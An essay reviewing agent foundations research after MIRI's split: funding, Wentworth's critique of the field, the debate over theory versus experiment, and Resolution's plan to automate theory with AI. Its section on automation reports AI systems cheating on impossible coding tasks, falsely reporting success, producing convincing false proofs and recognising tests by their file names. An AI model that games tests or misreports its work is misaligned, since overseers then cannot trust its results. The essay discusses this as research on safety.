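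MIRI wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. One commenter on MIRI's announcement was surprised that it would not even give the theorists fiscal sponsorship, since a halt helps only if people use the extra time. MIRI's leaders hoped to leave alignment to people with enhanced intelligence, but the commenter thought it would still be better to give those people as much earlier work as possible. Another commenter said the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights, so a longer delay achieves little if the rate is close to zero.

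A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the employee was glad that the field existed. MIRI remained open to alignment projects, including ones that would be useful only after a pause, if they suited MIRI or were unlikely to happen anywhere else.

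The formula applies to the world as a whole, so MIRI can reasonably work on the delay if somebody else works on the rate. But in June 2024 the theorists had no other institution to go to. The argument is stronger as advice to students. Anyone who started learning the subject when a halt began would spend the first few years of the halt catching up, so it helps to train people beforehand.

Gillen, who announced the new team at Resolution, generally ranks delaying superintelligence above technical safety work. A student who agrees and would be equally good at either should probably go into policy. But few people are equally good at provability logic and persuading legislators, and Gillen evidently thinks his ranking is compatible with doing theory.

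### A home that believes in the work

Some commenters thought the split would be good for the researchers. A separate group could raise money from donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics, and MIRI could take more controversial positions without involving the researchers. Another commenter warned the researchers against trying hard to agree on a single agenda, and preferred an umbrella organisation where joint projects could develop on their own.

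For two years, no organisation appeared that could pay all the former MIRI theorists. Those who welcomed the split were right that MIRI had become a poor place for their research, but they were comparing it with an organisation that did not yet exist. The researchers kept working in the meantime. Students were hurt more, because in 2025 they could find a few hours of supervision but no group of former MIRI theorists that could hire them.

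Resolution, which now employs the team, isn't quite the home that the commenters described, because its emphasis on automating research makes Gillen uneasy.

### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 John Wentworth, who studies the concepts that different minds should share, published a postmortem of alignment research. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that most researchers choose problems because they are easy, like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

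Wentworth thinks much of this is due to selection. Suppose two beginners each have a few months of funding. Alice tries to find a way to make an AI system reveal what it knows. She learns why this is hard, realises she is making no progress, and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and has some small results to show. Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something but can't easily measure whether it matters, so he gets more money. Over time the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth acknowledges that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

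He also thinks newcomers flinch from hard problems. A third beginner, Carol, notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how anyone could manage without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and returns to an easier version of the problem. Afterwards she finds a justification, for instance that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem.

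Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thinks the typical science undergraduates in these clubs cannot make progress on the hard problems, because that takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. The job title doesn't matter, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. But after trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would recruit physicists and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

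Wentworth gives no figures for the recruitment claim, and MATS's experience does not fit it. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, writing from MATS's perspective, said that only about 20% of its fellows in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among its main sources of applicants. His confidence in physicists comes partly from the people he met at ILIAD, who had already chosen to spend a week on theory. One of the conference's organisers was uncomfortable with the praise and thought blanket dismissals of mainstream research were silly.

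The argument about selection is stronger, since it depends only on funders rewarding visible results. It is also consistent with Dovetail's first fellowship, which had produced no papers after several months. But another commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong, and someone who refuses to be distracted may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter.

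A doctoral student in physics, the kind of recruit Wentworth wanted, asked in the same discussion what to do next, and offered to be an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions. The replies conflicted and left the student with no obvious place to go. One person suggested the PIBBSS fellowship. Another suggested MATS, saying that even a useless project there would lead to useful arguments with colleagues. A third thought MATS would push the student towards easy problems, and that $30,000 a year to think from scratch would be better. The person from MATS defended its mentoring but agreed that fellows had to write competitive grant applications too soon, and wanted to give some of them one or two years of unconditional funding.

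Two other comments help to explain why. One was that BlueDot, whose introductory course was the standard recommendation for newcomers, had dropped its agent foundations module. The other came from a researcher MIRI had once supported, who thought Wentworth had overlooked MIRI's role. When MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. The researcher thought MIRI was too confident in its pessimism and had engaged too little with earlier research.

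### Do theorems about ideal agents apply to neural networks?

One critic directed Wentworth's charge at agent foundations itself, calling the work "a castle in the clouds". The critic argued that alignment research became grounded in reality only when people began experimenting on real machine learning models, and that the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to do so. The critic objected that theorists sometimes assumed unlimited computing power, or a strict boundary between an agent's decisions and the outside world.

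Someone replied that every mathematical science, including machine learning, studies how its models behave at infinity. They added that machine learning researchers usually take the boundary between an agent and its environment for granted, while embedded agency tries to do without it. This is a good answer to the complaint about boundaries, but a weaker one on infinity, because a limit is informative only if real systems come close enough to it.

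A more specific doubt concerns language models. According to another critic, the older theory assumed that one could separate a system's decision-making from its beliefs about the world. It also assumed that the decision-making part would be simple enough for people to understand, and would approach a theoretical ideal as systems improved. But a language model combines decision-making and beliefs in one neural network. If the critic is right, students of decision theory may be learning about a component that real systems do not have.

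Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends the older method. He says he finds it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. He argues that with AI, people already know the laws (the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms) and want to know what follows from them. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to test a theory would be too dangerous. He compares his work to Alan Turing's in 1936, which he doubts involved any experiments.

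The longest reply to Altair is probably the strongest recent statement of the case against theory, although its author does not work on AI safety. The critic argues that researchers may not have a superintelligence to study, but they do have people, as well as AI models that are somewhat agentic and cost very little to test. If a theory of agency offers no insight into either, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems. The critic also asks which parts of a real mind's behaviour are well described by treating it as an agent, and doubts that anyone can answer this without new data. The critic does not see Turing's success as a good precedent, because computation may be unusually easy to define neatly, and because people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest.

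Another commenter answered with examples from the history of science, including information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. Most experiments lead nowhere too, and a few conceptual successes can make up for many failures. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test and correct them. In a similar exchange, a theorist said the aim was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the sceptic asked to see some. Eisenstat's theory of condensation may be the former MIRI group's best candidate for such a theory, if someone can apply it to the inside of a neural network, as Demski suggests.

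The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on *What just happened*, Richard Ngo's retrospective on alignment research. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo thinks science advances through new concepts and that the field's biggest mistake was failing to recognise this. One commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and that any such theory would need absurd simplifications. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. Before anyone understands a subject, it looks much like one that is inherently messy. He accepted that some fields stay messy.

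The most damaging comment came from an early contributor on the theorists' side. A well-known paper on how programs can use Löb's theorem to cooperate credits this person with its main result. The contributor described agent foundations as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and saw little connection between it and the AI systems that companies are now building.

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* proposes a compromise between the overly strong assumption that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023 and the overly weak one that they will be agents of some kind. Future systems will probably be neural networks, so theorists should study how neural networks learn. Iliad's course has a similar emphasis. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical even of this kind of theory, because nearly all progress in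 deep learning has come from experiments and crude tricks, and progress in alignment probably will too.

That is a reasonable forecast for any problem where people can fail and try again. Engineers built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, and learned from the ones that broke. The case for agent foundations is strongest if people could not recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligent system. It would be much weaker if present methods were enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. The article argues against this optimism.

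### Can AI do the mathematics?

Resolution is betting that AI systems can now speed up theory as well as experiments. When AI can generate far more research than people can read, the hard part is telling real progress from apparent progress, and Resolution thinks theory is a better filter than experiments alone. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, not just the one an experiment tests. Resolution considers a proof worth a thousand experiments and even a "pseudo-proof" worth hundreds.

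Resolution wants to use both theory and experiment. A theory suggests an experiment, and the result changes the theory, so either one can expose a false idea. Resolution expects its theories to be highly simplified, so even a formal proof will leave something for an experiment to check.

Its main evidence is a result in geometry. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. In 2026 frontier AI models did the mathematics that disproved this. This was original research on a famous problem, so it would be a mistake to plan a career in theory assuming that AI can do only textbook exercises.

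But Erdős had already stated the question precisely. Resolution attributes the recent successes on his problems to a system that people developed interactively and then ran on a large set of well-defined problems. Agent foundations has few such problems. In the tiling problem, for example, the hard part has been to say what kind of trust would count as a solution. Resolution therefore expects its own automation to begin more modestly, with people and AI systems gradually building something together, as programmers now do, and with one model checking the work of another from a different family.

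The most detailed objections are in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). Its co-authors include Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who helped start Resolution the following month. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding what the theorem implies about a real AI system is fuzzy. It also belongs to a group of tasks that people tend to misjudge systematically.

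Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find. Developers train the systems to produce work that people approve of, so the surviving errors will be the ones people miss. The systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for, such as putting a test for deceptive behaviour in a file whose name reveals to the model that it is a test. The systems also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues say AI systems already produce convincing but false proofs, among other errors. They also cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success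 in 29% of samples.

Even correct results can be misleading when combined. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goal, and ten papers each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is, the probability is still about 5%, some fifty times higher. In theoretical research, the shared assumption may be a definition. An AI system could prove a hundred valid theorems about trust that are all irrelevant because they share a bad definition of it.

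Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about using automated research to decide whether a more powerful system is safe to deploy, where people may not be able to correct a mistake. A mistake in pure theory mostly wastes time, so automation could still help agent foundations before anyone trusts it to make deployment decisions. Resolution shares the doubts and is not confident that automation will work soon enough.

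### What is left for a trainee?

If AI takes over most of the proving, people will still have to choose the definitions, judge whether a result is relevant, and notice when apparent progress is false. A computer could check every line of Demski's weaker tiling theorems and find no error, because the problem is in their assumptions, which someone has to check against the question the theorems were supposed to answer.

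Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for the early stages of automation. People choose the goals, judge how far results apply outside the experiment, and decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. Later, AI systems propose the research programmes themselves, and people act more like a funding body that assesses the results.

The trainee's advantage may therefore be temporary. Resolution argues that anyone who believes in AGI must also believe that machines can acquire a researcher's judgement, although they currently have less of it than the best people do. If a student needs five years to develop good judgement, AI could catch up by then. But people would still need a way to tell whether it had. Bowkis and colleagues think there has been minimal progress on training AI systems to reliably do tasks that people cannot reliably assess. Until that changes,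 it would be risky to have nobody who can recognise a bad definition.

### How would anyone acquire the judgement?

People have usually learned it by doing smaller tasks beside someone more experienced, and AI can now do many of those tasks. Clark describes a benchmark of 82 jobs that a research intern might do, such as checking a paper's claims against its data or recognising after five failed attempts that an approach is a dead end. The best system tested by June 2026 scored 68.3%. Researchers, some of them undergraduate interns, chose tasks that are straightforward for people but hard for AI, so the score probably understates how much of an intern's routine work AI can do.

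This affects experimental research first, but it affects theory too. Making a mentor's idea rigorous, as Kosoy's trainees do, and explaining existing research, as Dovetail's first fellows did, are good ways to learn. Increasingly, though, a supervisor could ask an AI system to do either task the same afternoon. By doing that instead of taking a student, the supervisor would lose little output and save many hours.

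Resolution's plan compares a good researcher directing AI systems to a professor whose early success earns a larger laboratory, which lets the professor's judgement guide more work. In an ordinary laboratory, though, the additional workers are students, and some of them later become professors. AI systems may produce as much research without training anyone who can replace the professor. Resolution hopes to collect data from which models can learn better judgement, but it acknowledges that nobody knows how to transfer judgement deliberately.

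Programmes could respond by funding learning itself, as a medical school does, and by letting students do work that a machine could do faster. A student who has proved ten minor results about a definition will probably understand its faults better than one who has read ten proofs. AFFINE's rule against problems that could be solved in a month is also likely to keep students away from the tasks that AI does best.

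Some of the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose for AI could also train people. In one, a team hides errors in research papers and another tries to find them. In another, an AI system receives the notes and partial results of a finished project and has to continue from there. A supervisor could give a student such material, ending just before someone discovered that a definition was bad, and ask what to do next. Demski's recordings of his AI Safety Camp meetings would suit this well if he published more of them.
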